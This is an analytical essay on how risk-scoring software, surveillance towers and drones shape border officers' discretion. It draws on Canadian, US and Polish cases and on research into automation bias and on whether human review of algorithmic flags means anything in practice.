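# How risk scores and drone footage change the work and judgement of frontline border officers

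## How border officers decide, and what risk scores and drone footage add

Border officers decide whom to let through, whom to question for longer, whom to detain and, on some stretches of desert and sea, whom to rescue. They have long relied on travel documents, a short conversation and what they can see from the booth or the truck. Many now also have risk scores and aerial footage. A risk score is a number or category, computed from data, that estimates how likely a person, vehicle or shipment is to break a rule. Aerial footage is daylight or thermal video from a drone or, in some places, a crewed aircraft. Software now marks the people and vehicles in some of it.

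Agencies tend to present these tools as help for an officer who still makes the decision. In its *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) called the system a "decision support tool". The system checks data on travellers and cargo against law enforcement records. Some critics think it decides in practice and the officer signs off. Others think officers still use their own judgement whatever the screen shows, or that the judgement has moved to the people who design and run the targeting.

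Officers have to choose whom and what to search because they cannot search everyone and everything that crosses. In fiscal year 2024, more than 98.4 million passenger vehicles, 13.0 million commercial vehicles and 40.3 million pedestrians entered the United States by land, according to *Land Port Inspections* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### The people involved

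At an official crossing, every traveller first meets an officer at primary inspection. In the United States, according to GAO, the officer asks about the purpose of the trip and any goods, examines the passport or visa, and reads the information about the traveller in US Customs and Border Protection's (CBP) traveller-processing system. The officer then admits the traveller or sends them to secondary examination, where colleagues can ask more questions, bring in a dog, X-ray the car or take it apart.

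Martin Bolduc, then a vice-president of the Canada Border Services Agency, told a parliamentary committee in the first half of the 2010s that the encounter with a border officer lasts 45 to 55 seconds, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He recalled starting 25 years earlier "with no supporting system", whereas by the time he testified the risk assessment took place "well in advance". He added that a referral to secondary inspection is not always an accusation, since some people just have goods to declare.

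Officers in US car lanes still often compare faces with passport photos by eye, without other aids, according to Biometric Update's *Inspector general finds CBP let migrants enter US with fake ID documents*. Auditors visiting Nogales, Arizona, observed a case in which someone with fraudulent papers passed primary inspection in a vehicle lane and was noticed only at a later check.

Patrol agents work between official border crossings, where they have to find people before they can check anyone's documents. A US Border Patrol job advertisement on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, lists the typical tasks: keeping watch from hidden positions, responding to electronic sensor alarms, following tracks on the ground, and using infrared scopes at night.

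Two other jobs involve little or no contact with travellers. A sensor operator steers the camera of a drone or tower and reports what it shows. A targeting analyst goes through passenger or cargo data before arrival and picks cases for closer review. Some analysts work in targeting centres far from any border post, but local staff do this work too. GAO explains that staff at American ports and field offices read seizure and arrest reports, look for people or vehicles with links to known criminals, and place a "lookout" on them. The system then flags them for the officer if they turn up at a land crossing.

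### Discretion, before any new tool

Discretion is an officer's freedom, within the law, to choose what to do in a particular case. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that officials with this freedom in effect make policy, because the public experiences the state through their choices. Border officers can have a great deal of discretion. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's rulebook for crossing its members' frontiers, lets police check people near internal borders without reasonable suspicion, provided the checks do not amount to systematic border control. Poland treats its whole territory as borderland for this purpose, so its guards can stop anyone in the country at any time.

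Maryla Klajn, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, spent six months with those guards on the German border. Her thesis, *Agents of change?* (Klajn, 2026), draws on 905 hours of observation, 591 of them on patrol, and on 37 interviews and 12 focus groups. One chapter dates the fieldwork to 2018–2020 and another to the second half of 2018. The stops she recounts in detail involved no risk scores or drones, so they give a fair picture of how guards make decisions without the tools that agencies are now adding.

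The guards had official "risk analysis profiles" to guide them, but Klajn and van der Woude (2026) found in *Understanding the performance of discretion at the Polish-German border* that many relied on intuition instead. In one stop they describe, two Polish guards and a German officer saw a new white BMW pull into a service station and two young men with slightly darker skin get out. The guards talked about terrorists posing as refugees and wondered whether the plates would be French or German. The plates were Estonian, and so were the men, who were on their way home. The guards doubted the documents and called in to verify them. Then one of them noticed a baseball bat under the luggage, which gave the officers a reason to search the car and the men. They carried out the search violently and found nothing illegal.

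At each stage of that stop, the evidence went against the first guess, but the guess did not change. Officers can cling to a hunch in this way, and much of the worry about risk scores is that they will do the same with a computer's output.

In a second case, guards had detained three Vietnamese travellers, two of whom said they were 16 and 17, which should have triggered special procedures for minors. An officer with the pseudonym Nick said they were lying and did not start them. About 48 hours later, a medical examiner called by a different officer judged one of them to be a minor. The law gave Nick no discretion on this point, but his commanders still commended him for the arrests. The force also ran a formal points system that tied resources to detentions and deportations, and officers believed that their careers and pensions depended on it.

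In the third case, at a quiet outpost in the woods, a guard pretended to telephone the employers named on some seasonal workers' visas, then shouted that he had caught the passengers lying. One woman admitted she had left her job. She lost her visa and was banned from re-entering for at least six months. When asked about the trick, an officer at a busier outpost laughed and said his unit no longer did it because "we're not supposed to".

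Guards under the same law and the same headquarters therefore worked differently at posts a short drive apart. Klajn and van der Woude attribute this partly to the pressure on the small outpost to deliver results with hardly any traffic. They write that its guards frequently stopped 15 to 20 people or vehicles in a shift, while guards at a post near several busy roads stopped a few. Klajn's own observation forms show a smaller gap, with 116 forms from 169 hours of patrol at the quiet outpost and 99 from 177 hours at the busy one. One form may have covered a whole vanload of passengers, so the forms don't directly contradict the written account, but the difference between the posts was probably smaller than that account suggests.

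Klajn concludes that guards used informal indicators such as skin colour, accent, vehicle type and demeanour. They talked about "gut feeling", but they had learned these cues from training and from one another, and commanders shaped how they applied them. *Paper versus practice* (2026), Leiden University's news item about the thesis, describes the guards as deciding from experience, culture and emotion and not from rules or laws, which seems too strong. Klajn's evidence has the usual limits, since the guards knew she was watching, she could not see internal records or performance data, and she did not collect the accounts of the people they stopped. She also studied only one force on one border, while a nationalist government was in power.

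### How a risk score is made

A risk score starts with records such as bookings, cargo manifests, earlier crossings and past seizures. For flights into Europe, airlines send booking and check-in data to a national Passenger Information Unit, which checks every passenger against watchlists and profiles (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024, *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*). Matching against a watchlist is simpler, because the software only looks for a name on a list. Profiles and scores are used to assess people who are not on any list, and there are two main ways to produce them.

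In the older method, staff themselves write targeting scenarios, which are sets of indicators that select matching travellers or goods for closer review. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment*, the patterns in the US Automated Targeting System come from officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, past cases and raw intelligence. One example it gives is a commodity rarely imported from a particular country. A 2006 DHS notice describes the system as using such rules to assign a level of risk to each person and item. Because a person wrote the scenario, someone else can read it and work out why it selected a given traveller, even if the scenario is a bad one.

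With a trained model, staff supply past cases whose outcome they know, and software works out how much weight each indicator should carry. One common form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where each x records whether an indicator is present (1) or absent (0), each w is the weight the software has learned for it, b sets the starting level, and p is the estimated probability of a violation. Take an invented model for cars with b = −5, a weight of 2 for "registered in the last month" and a weight of 1 for "first crossing". A car with neither feature scores about 0.7%. A newly registered car that has crossed before scores 4.7%, and a newly registered car on its first crossing scores 12%.

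Someone has to pick a threshold before these numbers can be used. At 10%, only the last car produces a flag, an output that singles it out for attention. At 4%, the second car does too. The model can't determine the right threshold, which depends on how many cars the secondary bays can handle and how much the agency minds stopping innocent people, so managers have to choose it. Real models use many more indicators and often a more complicated formula, which makes it harder to explain a particular flag to the officer who receives it.

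Both methods repeat past judgements. A scenario built on officers' experience will include their habits. A trained model repeats them less obviously, because an agency usually learns whether a car held contraband only if someone searched it. If the guards at the service station had been producing training data, it would have included many cars like that BMW and little about the cars they waved past.

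Both methods are now in use. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS's list of its AI systems for 2025 includes a "Passport Anomaly Model", while Yang and colleagues stress that automated decisions at borders can rest on quite simple software. An officer may not be able to tell which method produced a flag. The officer may see only an instruction to refer someone, or may see a graded prompt such as Canada's Traveller Compliance Indicator.

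### From the camera to the patrol

Aerial footage reaches the person who acts on it less directly. A sensor operator watches the video and decides where to point the camera, when to zoom in and what to report. The operator passes a description and a location to a control room, or straight to a patrol, and the patrol goes to look. An agent on the ground may never see the footage, and may only hear over the radio that four people are heading north along a wash.

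Software has begun to take over parts of the operator's job. CBP has an autonomous system that detects and distinguishes between people, animals and vehicles along the border, according to Just Security, a US law and policy site. In its 2024–2028 strategy, the Border Patrol anticipates technology that will also track "in near real-time" what it has classified, as quoted in Reader Supported News' *Border Patrol Wants Advanced AI to Spy on American Cities*.

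A plan from November 2026 would go further. *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026) describes procurement records for drones that would wait in docking stations and launch by themselves when a tower or ground sensor raised an alert. They would be in the air within five minutes, with a goal of three. Software would then find and follow several "items of interest" at once, by day or night, and turn the camera towards them. It would also alert agents, who could receive live video and coordinates in the field. Software would thus do the searching and camera pointing that an operator does now. CBP is still researching what is on the market, and the records show no decision to buy.

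Ordinary surveillance drones are already common. More than 650 were flying along the US border with Mexico by June 2026, a twentyfold increase under the Trump administration, according to El Imparcial's *Trump multiplica por 20 los drones en la frontera con México* (2026). Yang and colleagues note that Europe's border agency, Frontex, uses video from drones and planes.

Drones, crewed aircraft and fixed camera towers work differently, though public debate often lumps them together. A tower covers the same ground all the time and has no view behind a hill. The US towers use radar to detect movement and then automatically turn a camera towards it, according to the version of Rahman's article that Inland News Today reprinted. A small drone can fly behind the hill, but only until its battery runs down. A crewed aircraft usually covers much more ground or sea, and its crew can look out of the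 window as well as at a screen.

So evidence about one of the three applies only partly to the others. Research on how well people recognise a figure in thermal video probably applies to all three. Findings about gaps in coverage, or the time it takes to reach someone, probably don't. This matters because some of the most detailed recent reporting is about towers, including *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), which investigates migrant deaths. *Trump administration's $46 billion 'smart wall' races ahead on the US-Mexico border* (Santana, 2026) describes the American "smart wall" as steel fencing combined with sensors and cameras, so it too is mostly fixed equipment.

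### From a flag to a recorded decision

Risk scores and drone footage enter an officer's work at the same point and start a similar sequence. The officer receives a flag or sighting, interprets it, takes action, and records the decision.

Caroline Xavier, another vice-president of the Canadian agency, described this process at a land crossing in testimony on openparliament.ca. The officer swipes the passport, which creates a record, and a reader may capture the licence plate. A target, a lookout or "something of an anomaly" can lead to a referral to secondary inspection. The officer then closes the case with some remarks. Xavier says little about interpretation, when the officer has to work out what the flag means for this particular person. The lookout may be for someone else with the same name, and the anomaly may be a forged passport or a typing error. On patrol, an officer might have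 to work out whether the warm shapes on the screen are smugglers, hikers or cattle, and whether any of them is in trouble.

The last step, recording what happened, takes some judgement. Canada's auditors found that plate records and passport swipes sometimes failed to match. Officers there write notes by hand as well as in computer systems, and the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) reports that it has audited those notebooks. The record also depends on the categories available. When Frontex was building Eurosur, the network through which European states share a map of events at their external borders, its project manager sorted incidents into "illegal immigration", "crime", "crisis" and "other". In a 2012 interview in *EUROSUR on the Screen*, a chapter of the book *Mediated Borders*, he gave the example of a border guard helicopter taking people off a boat, which the member states wanted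 to file under crisis. An officer who saw the same boat an hour earlier, with nobody yet in the water, might have filed it under illegal immigration, and an analyst drawing up next year's risk profile would find it there.

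## The view that the tools advise and the officer decides

Border agencies argue that officers can't look closely at every car or watch every valley, so something has to direct their attention. They say software can do part of that faster and more consistently than a person near the end of a shift. In their account, the officer then looks at what the software has picked out, considers anything it missed, and decides what to do. Agencies expect this to get honest travellers through faster, let patrols know what they are driving towards, and make rescues quicker.

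Much of this is plausible, but agencies have published far more about what they expect the tools to do than about what the tools have done. Some of their best evidence is about officers and analysts working without the tools.

### More travellers than officers can search

Canada is a good place to test the argument because its border agency, the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA), publishes a lot of figures. CBSA's *Fact sheets* (2026) reports 82.3 million travellers in 2025, about 42 million of them by road. The agency has just over 8,500 frontline staff across airports, seaports and 117 land crossings. According to CBSA's *Key issues* (2025), a briefing for a change of minister, primary inspection takes up half of officers' time at peak hours.

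Alongside its new scoring tool, CBSA plans to hire 1,000 new officers over three years. But the agency claims that hiring could not add capacity in the way the tool would, according to *Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (Moosapeta, 2025).

Volume alone is a fairly weak argument here, because queues at Canadian land crossings don't look like an emergency. CBSA's *2026 to 2027 Departmental Plan* shows that the agency met its highway waiting-time standard between 93.7% and 96% of the time in the last three years it reported, against a target of 95%. The ministerial briefing also recorded that land traffic fell about 31% compared with the same period in 2024, after the United States announced new tariffs.

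The better argument is that officers find violations far more often when they search selected travellers than when they search at random. CBSA compares random searches of travellers' goods with searches where someone had a reason to look. In the three years reported, the searches with a reason turned up violations 13.7 to 17.3 times as often.

Searches that find violations 15 times as often as random searches can still involve many innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 travellers is breaking a rule. Those searches would find something 7.5% of the time, and more than nine in ten of the people searched would have done nothing wrong. CBSA hopes to reduce the number of innocent people searched.

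These figures cover the whole country, while the scoring tool has been running at only six crossings, so they mostly describe what officers and analysts achieve without it. That makes them a demanding standard for judging the tool.

### Canada's Traveller Compliance Indicator

CBSA developed the Traveller Compliance Indicator in-house and has been piloting it at six land crossings since 2023. It has not disclosed which six. To build the tool, the agency used five years of its own traveller data to work out what compliant travel usually looks like.

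When someone arrives, the software gathers data on them from several existing databases. Moosapeta lists the inputs as the person's travel history, means of transport and type of identification, whether they are alone, and vehicle details such as the licence plate. The software compares these with the established patterns and produces a compliance score.

Accounts differ slightly on what the officer then sees. Moosapeta describes a flag showing whether the person's "information matches a compliance pattern", which sounds reassuring. CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify ‘higher-risk travellers’* describes a tool that flags people at higher risk of breaking the rules. These could be two ends of the same scale, but an officer might well treat "no match" differently from "higher risk".

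The officer's next step is to release the traveller or refer them to secondary examination. CBSA's *Traveller Modernization*, a set of slides for a Senate committee, shows how this is meant to work in the computer system the agency is building for its officers. A camera reads the licence plate as the car pulls up. The indicator then appears on the officer's screen next to the traveller's photo and customs declaration, if the traveller sent them in advance. If the officer refers someone, the colleagues in secondary get a digital form on a smartphone instead of a slip of paper.

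CBSA spokesperson Luke Reimer wrote in an email to CTV News, quoted by CP24, that the decision to refer rests with the officer and that the indicator "does not replace officer judgement or automatically determine outcomes". The tool's purpose has changed little since CBSA's *Departmental Plan (2023 to 2024)*, which proposed using people's history of compliance to reduce needless referrals. On this account, the indicator mainly gives officers a reason not to refer people. A driver who has crossed every week for years without trouble would be less likely to be held for an hour because an officer thought the van looked suspicious.

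According to Moosapeta, the agency acknowledged in its report to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how federal departments are run, that an officer who acts on a wrong flag could cause longer-term effects. For example, travel history feeds the score, so if a mistaken referral stayed in that history and counted against the traveller, it could make another referral more likely. If a wrongly low risk score helped someone bring in a gun, the mistake might never be discovered.

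The warning also helps clarify what "advice" can mean. If officers ignored the indicator, wrong flags would do no harm, but CBSA wouldn't get the reduction in needless referrals it expects, because that depends on the indicator changing some officers' minds. The agency therefore can't coherently claim that the tool has no influence on the outcome. It can claim that officers treat the score as one piece of evidence and override it when what they see and hear points the other way, but a policy statement can't establish that officers behave this way.

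Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor who works on responsible AI, told CTV News that officers are likely to defer to the algorithm instead of deciding for themselves. He attributed this to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. He thought officers would need extensive training in how reliable the tool is, but he still called such bias "bound to happen". He based this prediction on research on other systems and had no data from the six crossings.

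### What the pilot has shown so far

CBSA doesn't seem to have much data to offer in reply. About two years into the pilot, Reimer was still telling CTV News that the agency expected the tool to "help to reduce" referrals that turn up nothing. He also provided figures showing that secondary examinations had been largely steady or falling over the previous year. But land traffic fell steeply in 2025, which would reduce examinations with or without the tool, and most crossings didn't have the indicator.

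A fair test would not be very difficult. CBSA could compare the six pilot crossings with similar ones before and after 2023, and check whether a larger share of referrals led officers to find something. It would also need to search some of the people whom the indicator marked as compliant, to learn whom the tool had missed. It could do this through the random searches it already carries out.

The most concrete benefit in the Senate slides is an estimated saving of about 13 seconds per traveller at primary inspection, a large share of an encounter that CBSA says used to last 45 to 55 seconds. The saving comes from travellers sending their details ahead, so that in most cases the officer no longer has to ask for a passport and scan it. The indicator has little to do with it. CBSA expected about 9 million people a year to send their details ahead, or 15% of roughly 60 million land entries. Saving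 13 seconds on each would free about 32,500 hours a year, which is less than four hours for each frontline officer in the agency. Road traffic in 2025 was well below 60 million, so the actual saving would probably be smaller.

The change could affect the officer's judgement as well as the queue. An officer who no longer handles the passport has a little less evidence of their own to weigh against the score. CBSA says officers will spend the time they save on unknown or higher-risk travellers, which is reasonable as long as the score identifies those travellers well.

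The indicator cost about C$15.3 million, which is cheap for a government computing project and slightly under budget. CBSA expects to spend about C$700,000 a year running it. The agency plans to have it at every land crossing by late 2027, and at airports and seaports later.

Meeting that date probably depends on the new officer system, a much bigger project. CBSA gives that system a budget of C$123.2 million and a completion date of March 2029. In the Senate slides, it was due to start at land crossings in spring 2026. By May 2026, the plan was to start at four crossings that summer and expand nationally from early 2027. *Canada plans major overhaul of passport checks at US border* (Percival, 2026) still described both steps as plans on 5 December 2026. The project that lets drivers send their details ahead is due to start in early 2028, after planning that the agency admitted had taken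 "longer than expected". If these dates hold, officers will have the indicator everywhere on the land border before they get most of the 13 seconds.

### Towers and drones

The argument for using surveillance tools between official crossings is that a patrol agent can't see over a ridge, and a person watching a camera feed of empty desert will eventually look away. US Border Patrol's autonomous towers, which CBP made an official programme in 2020, are supposed to monitor the land instead. When a tower's radar picks up movement, its camera turns towards it and an algorithm works out whether it is a person or a vehicle. If it is either, the system alerts an agent. Rahman reports that the agent makes the final decision about what the tower has detected.

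This resembles the Canadian design, since software narrows down what deserves attention and a person judges the result. But at a land crossing, every traveller meets an officer, whatever their score, so an officer who notices something odd can still act on it. In the desert, if the algorithm mistakes a person for a deer, no alert goes out and there may be nobody else looking. The agent decides only the cases that the tower passes on. The advisory view is therefore stronger for false alerts, which an agent can dismiss, than for people the system misses.

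The docked drones that Border Patrol is considering would extend the same arrangement. A drone would film whatever had set off an alert, then fly back, land and recharge without help. Agents who know whether they will meet two people on foot or fifteen people and a truck can decide how many colleagues to bring. A drone could also show that a stray cow had set off the alert before agents drove an hour to check.

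Launching within the three-minute goal instead of the five-minute requirement would make little difference, since a person walking at 4 km/h covers about 200 metres in three minutes and 330 metres in five. Flight time could matter more. If the dock were 8 km away and the drone flew at 50 km/h (both invented figures), it would need almost ten more minutes to arrive, and the walker would by then be about a kilometre from the sensor they had triggered. A thermal camera would still have a decent chance of finding them in open country, but less of a chance in a canyon.

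None of this is a Border Patrol programme yet. When CBP published the procurement records on 6 November 2026, it had not decided to buy any drones, though it may invite some companies to demonstrate theirs.

The promise of quicker rescues has the least evidence behind it. Frontex (2025) makes the claim in general terms, presenting its aerial surveillance as "real-time intelligence to support rapid responses" in a short promotional text with no figures. Drones can help with rescues by finding people whom a patrol would have driven past. But Rahman's examples of "items of interest" from the American records are people suspected of crossing illegally, vehicles in remote areas and suspected contraband. Someone in trouble would presumably show up as one of the first group. An agent would then have to notice the trouble and send help, and O'Donnell and Guo's investigation of deaths near the towers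 is a reason not to assume that this would happen.

Arrest figures also don't show whether the towers work. DHS recorded 98,708 Border Patrol apprehensions on the southwest border in fiscal year 2026. That total falls when fewer people cross and rises when detection improves, so it doesn't show on its own how many people the towers found or missed. To know that, CBP would need an independent count of the people who passed within range.

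### The officer without the tool

Defenders of the tools argue that a risk score should be compared with the officers an agency really has, rather than with the careful, even-handed officer critics often use as the comparison. The Polish guards who searched the BMW used their own judgement throughout, and it's hard to see how a score could have made that stop much worse.

Canadian evidence on this point comes from CBSA's *Evaluation of travellers processing through a GBA+ lens*, which examined how the agency's practices affect different groups of travellers, mainly those who arrive by air. (GBA+ is the Canadian government's method for checking policies for unequal effects.) For the evaluation, the agency surveyed 922 border services officers and superintendents between 2 and 22 March 2020, according to CTV News' *One in four border officers witnessed discrimination by colleagues*. Of these,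 227 had directly witnessed a colleague discriminate against a traveller in the previous two years. Most of the 227 thought that race (162) or national or ethnic origin (173) was at least part of the reason, and many named both.

Only 36 of the witnesses reported what they had seen, while 94 did not. Some feared reprisals. Others thought the colleague could defend the decision by citing a "multiplicity of risk indicators". An officer who can choose among dozens of permitted indicators after the event can justify almost any referral, which is a weakness of unaided discretion. A score fixed before the officer speaks to the traveller would at least leave a record to compare the decision with, but the officer could also cite it as one more indicator to defend an unjustified referral.

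The survey is good evidence that discrimination was widely visible inside the agency, but it doesn't reliably show how often travellers experienced it. It also doesn't show that a quarter of officers discriminate, because several people may have seen the same incident, one colleague may account for many incidents, and a witness can misread what happened. The survey may also miss incidents, since officers work out of one another's sight and some may not recognise discrimination when they see it.

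The same evaluation contains a more direct comparison, which favours the tools. Between 2017 and 2020, CBSA's National Targeting Centre selected air passengers for contraband checks using targeting scenarios and reviews of flight lists. The evaluators grouped passengers by the average income of their country of citizenship. The centre's selections matched the income mix of arriving passengers more closely than airport officers' referrals did. The evaluators concluded that future training on unequal treatment should focus on the frontline.

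That is encouraging for anyone who wants more consistent decisions, but the comparison has limits. CBSA blacked out the percentages in the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap was large. A close match to the mix of arrivals also doesn't prove accuracy, since smuggling may be more common on some routes than others. Staff write the targeting centre's scenarios, and the agency then reviews them for human rights problems. The Traveller Compliance Indicator, by contrast, is a predictive model built on past records, including the results of the frontline referrals that did worse in this comparison. Bagheri's worry that such a tool could pick up old biases and "put them into action" applies much more directly to the indicator than to the scenarios.

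A consistent indicator can also repeat its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 42 million people who entered by road in 2025, that would be 420,000 people, and it might wrongly flag the same people on every trip. Officers' mistakes vary more from booth to booth. If someone is looking for it, though, a repeated error is easier to find and fix than thousands of separate ones.

Reimer told CTV News that CBSA plans to monitor the indicator's performance across different groups and keep working to reduce bias. Bagheri replied that the people who build a system have usually already done their best to avoid bias, so improving it takes independent scrutiny. At the time of the evaluation, CBSA kept travellers' demographic details separate from their examination results, which made it difficult to work out how often searches of a given group found anything. Unless it has since linked those records,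 the agency will struggle to tell whether the indicator leads to a higher rate of fruitless secondary examinations for some groups than for others.

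## The view that the system decides and human review is nominal

An officer can have the final say in law and still have very little left to decide. Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward who was writing in a personal capacity, makes this objection to DHS in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). DHS had declined to classify several of its immigration tools as "high impact", a label that would normally have required it to assess the tools' effects on people's rights, train staff adequately and let people appeal. DHS argued that the tools did not qualify because staff review the output before acting, so the output is not the "principal basis" for what they do. Froude thinks this defence rests on a myth because, in her view, people can't review a computer's output independently of its influence on them.

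### How a decision could be settled early

This argument starts with the steps taken before the officer sees anything. Someone chooses the records, and software picks out what looks unusual in them and reduces the result to a prompt. An officer in a Canadian car lane who sees the compliance indicator has no time to check the travel history behind it. The officer can disagree with the indicator, but mostly on the basis of what the driver says in under a minute.

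Cases the software doesn't flag are a harder problem, especially in the desert, because nobody can review an alert that never came. Even a perfectly attentive officer would face this problem, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on any claim about human weakness.

When a flag appears, it may change how the officer interprets everything that follows. A driver who hesitates over the name of their hotel might just seem tired, but if the screen has already marked them as high risk, the same hesitation can sound like a lie. Froude writes that outputs "cannot be unseen", and compares this to the way misinformation can affect people's memories. That analogy is rather distant from the situation of a trained officer at a booth, and research on how people use automated aids is more relevant.

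Time pressure and fear of blame could then push the officer towards compliance. Suppose an officer would suffer 100 times as much for waving through a smuggler whom the tool had flagged as for ordering a search that finds nothing. That officer does best to order a search whenever the chance of contraband is above about 1% (1/(100 + 1)), so even an unreliable flag is enough. The figure of 100 is invented, and this step is more an argument about incentives than a finding about border officers.

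Critics less often mention that fear of blame gives officers a reason to act on high risk scores but not to trust low ones. An officer who released a driver because the indicator showed a good record would still have to explain that decision if a gun turned up later. If officers follow high scores and discount low ones, a tool that an agency bought to reduce needless searches could increase them.

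### Are tower alerts like binoculars?

Froude applies her argument to the Border Patrol's autonomous towers. DHS says they are not high impact because the software "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". She answers that a tower selects what to flag and what to ignore, so it does more than extend an agent's sight as binoculars would. Since agents can't scan the whole border themselves, she argues, the alerts determine where armed officers go. The resulting encounters may lead to arrest, and she thinks even those that don't can seriously affect a migrant's rights and safety.

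She is right about the binoculars. An agent using them chooses where to point them and sees whatever is there, including things they weren't looking for. An agent who waits for a tower's alerts sees what the software has classified as a person or a vehicle.

But Froude goes too far when she calls border officials "entirely dependent" on the output. Agents also find people by older methods, such as following tracks. On a remote stretch, agents may rarely turn up without an alert, but they can still dismiss the alerts they receive.

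### Automation bias

Green (2022) reviews earlier research in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and explains that automation bias, which Bagheri predicted among Canadian officers, can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. An officer would make one by detaining a traveller because of a lookout for someone with the same name, even though the date of birth on the passport didn't match. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

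Omission errors can make human review useless without anyone noticing. For example, an agent watching camera feeds unaided might spot 60 of every 100 groups that cross, and new software might catch 80. If their misses are unrelated, an agent who keeps watching will find 12 of the 20 groups the software missed, for a total of 92. If the agent starts waiting for alerts, the total is 80, and the agent adds nothing to detection despite still being in the control room.

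In this invented case, the agency is still better off than when it caught 60 groups. It would be worse off if the software caught only 50 and the agent relied on it. So automation bias doesn't show that a tool is harmful, but it does mean an agency can't count the person and the software as two independent checks.

An officer who follows a tool is biased if they stick with its flag when the documents and the driver's answers clearly contradict it. But if the flags at a crossing had proved right nine times in ten, an officer with no other information would be sensible to act on them.

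Green adds that automating part of a job can make the rest harder, cause people's skills to decline, and reduce their sense of responsibility for the result. Border officers might be vulnerable to the loss of skill in particular. An officer who rarely has to pick out a suspicious car unaided may become worse at noticing when the tool has picked the wrong one.

### Policies that rely on a human reviewer

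Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined whether governments had good reason to treat human oversight as a safeguard. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, of which 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that a person keeps their discretion. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human input, which generally means that the reviewer can disagree with the tool, understands how it works and considers other information too.

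CBSA says its indicator "does not replace officer judgement", an assurance that belongs with the documents about discretion. New Jersey's courts used almost the same words to describe a tool that scores defendants before trial.

One of the two flaws Green found in these policies is that the evidence doesn't support them. An agency can satisfy a rule against "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves whatever appears on the screen. Discretion helps only if people can tell which outputs are wrong, and most of the research he reviews suggests they are bad at this. None of the documents that call for "meaningful" input defines it precisely, and Green thinks the elements usually associated with it either don't improve decisions or are extremely hard to achieve.

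The other flaw is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty tool look safe. The requirement also lets agencies and vendors blame the person at the end of the process, who may have had little chance of spotting the mistake.

Green's evidence comes largely from courts, policing, child welfare and experiments, so it may not fully apply to border officers checking cars. He makes a strong case that human review is an unreliable safeguard, but a weaker one that the system decides. He reports that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which means they made the decision themselves, even if they decided badly. He also reports that child-welfare staff in one Pennsylvania county caught many of their tool's errors.

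He would still allow governments to use algorithms with human oversight, but proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. An algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights should not be used, even if a person checks it. The agency would also have to produce evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

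Border agencies defend secrecy by arguing that smugglers would learn from any details they publish. That is a fair reason to withhold a list of indicators, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often officers caught deliberately planted errors, since smugglers would learn very little from that figure.

### From a number plate to a roadside search

In the Border Patrol's number-plate programme, someone can single out a driver long before the officer at the roadside does. Byron Tau and Garance Burke of the Associated Press uncovered how the programme works from interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of records. Their report, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (November 2025), describes a process that reaches far beyond the border.

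Cameras, some hidden inside traffic barrels, photograph passing cars. Software reads each plate and tags it with a location. The agency combines many of these readings into what it calls "patterns of life", and an algorithm flags unusual routes for a person to inspect. Tau and Burke could not find out exactly how the agency defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. Drivers have attracted attention for using backcountry roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region.

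A federal agent may then send a tip to local police, who find a traffic violation and pull the car over. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they wall off the real reason from the driver.

In March 2022, Bexar County deputies stopped Alek Schott near San Antonio at the Border Patrol's request. Federal agents knew that he had driven from Houston to Carrizo Springs, spent the night in a hotel about 80 miles from Mexico, and met a female colleague there in the morning before the two drove to a business meeting. Deputy Joel Babb told Schott that he had drifted over the painted line at the edge of the road. Schott denied this and said that video proved him right, according to the *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023), which his lawyers at the Institute for Justice filed in federal court. Deputies kept him at the roadside for more than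 an hour, searched the car and found nothing.

Babb was formally free to refuse the request and leave Schott alone. But he testified that under the Texas traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for", so once he had a tip he would have little trouble finding a reason. He also seems to have known little about how the federal agents produced their information, beyond that they watched travel patterns and had "a lot of toys", so he was in no position to judge whether the request was a good one.

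The agent who sends a tip and the deputy who receives it can each treat the other as the human review, because the agent can tell themselves that the deputy will make the decision and the deputy can assume that the agent has checked the data.

It's less clear how much the Schott case depended on software. A plate reader can't tell that someone met a colleague at a hotel, so federal agents must have looked into the trip in other ways before they asked for the stop. The decision does seem to have been largely settled before Babb saw the car, but people at the Border Patrol had helped to settle it.

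In another stop, in February 2025, a local officer in Kingsville, Texas, pulled over Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. Gutierrez Lugo was driving for a firm that carries belongings to families in Mexico. The Border Patrol had said that the vehicle could contain contraband. Officers searched it with his consent and found none, but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor said the money came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped an attempt to seize the cash and the truck. His employer estimates it spent $20,000 on lawyers.

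The search contradicted the tip, and the officer then treated the cash as a sign of a different crime. This is what one would expect if a flag affects how officers interpret what they find afterwards. It isn't proof, because some police officers would find that much cash suspicious without any tip.

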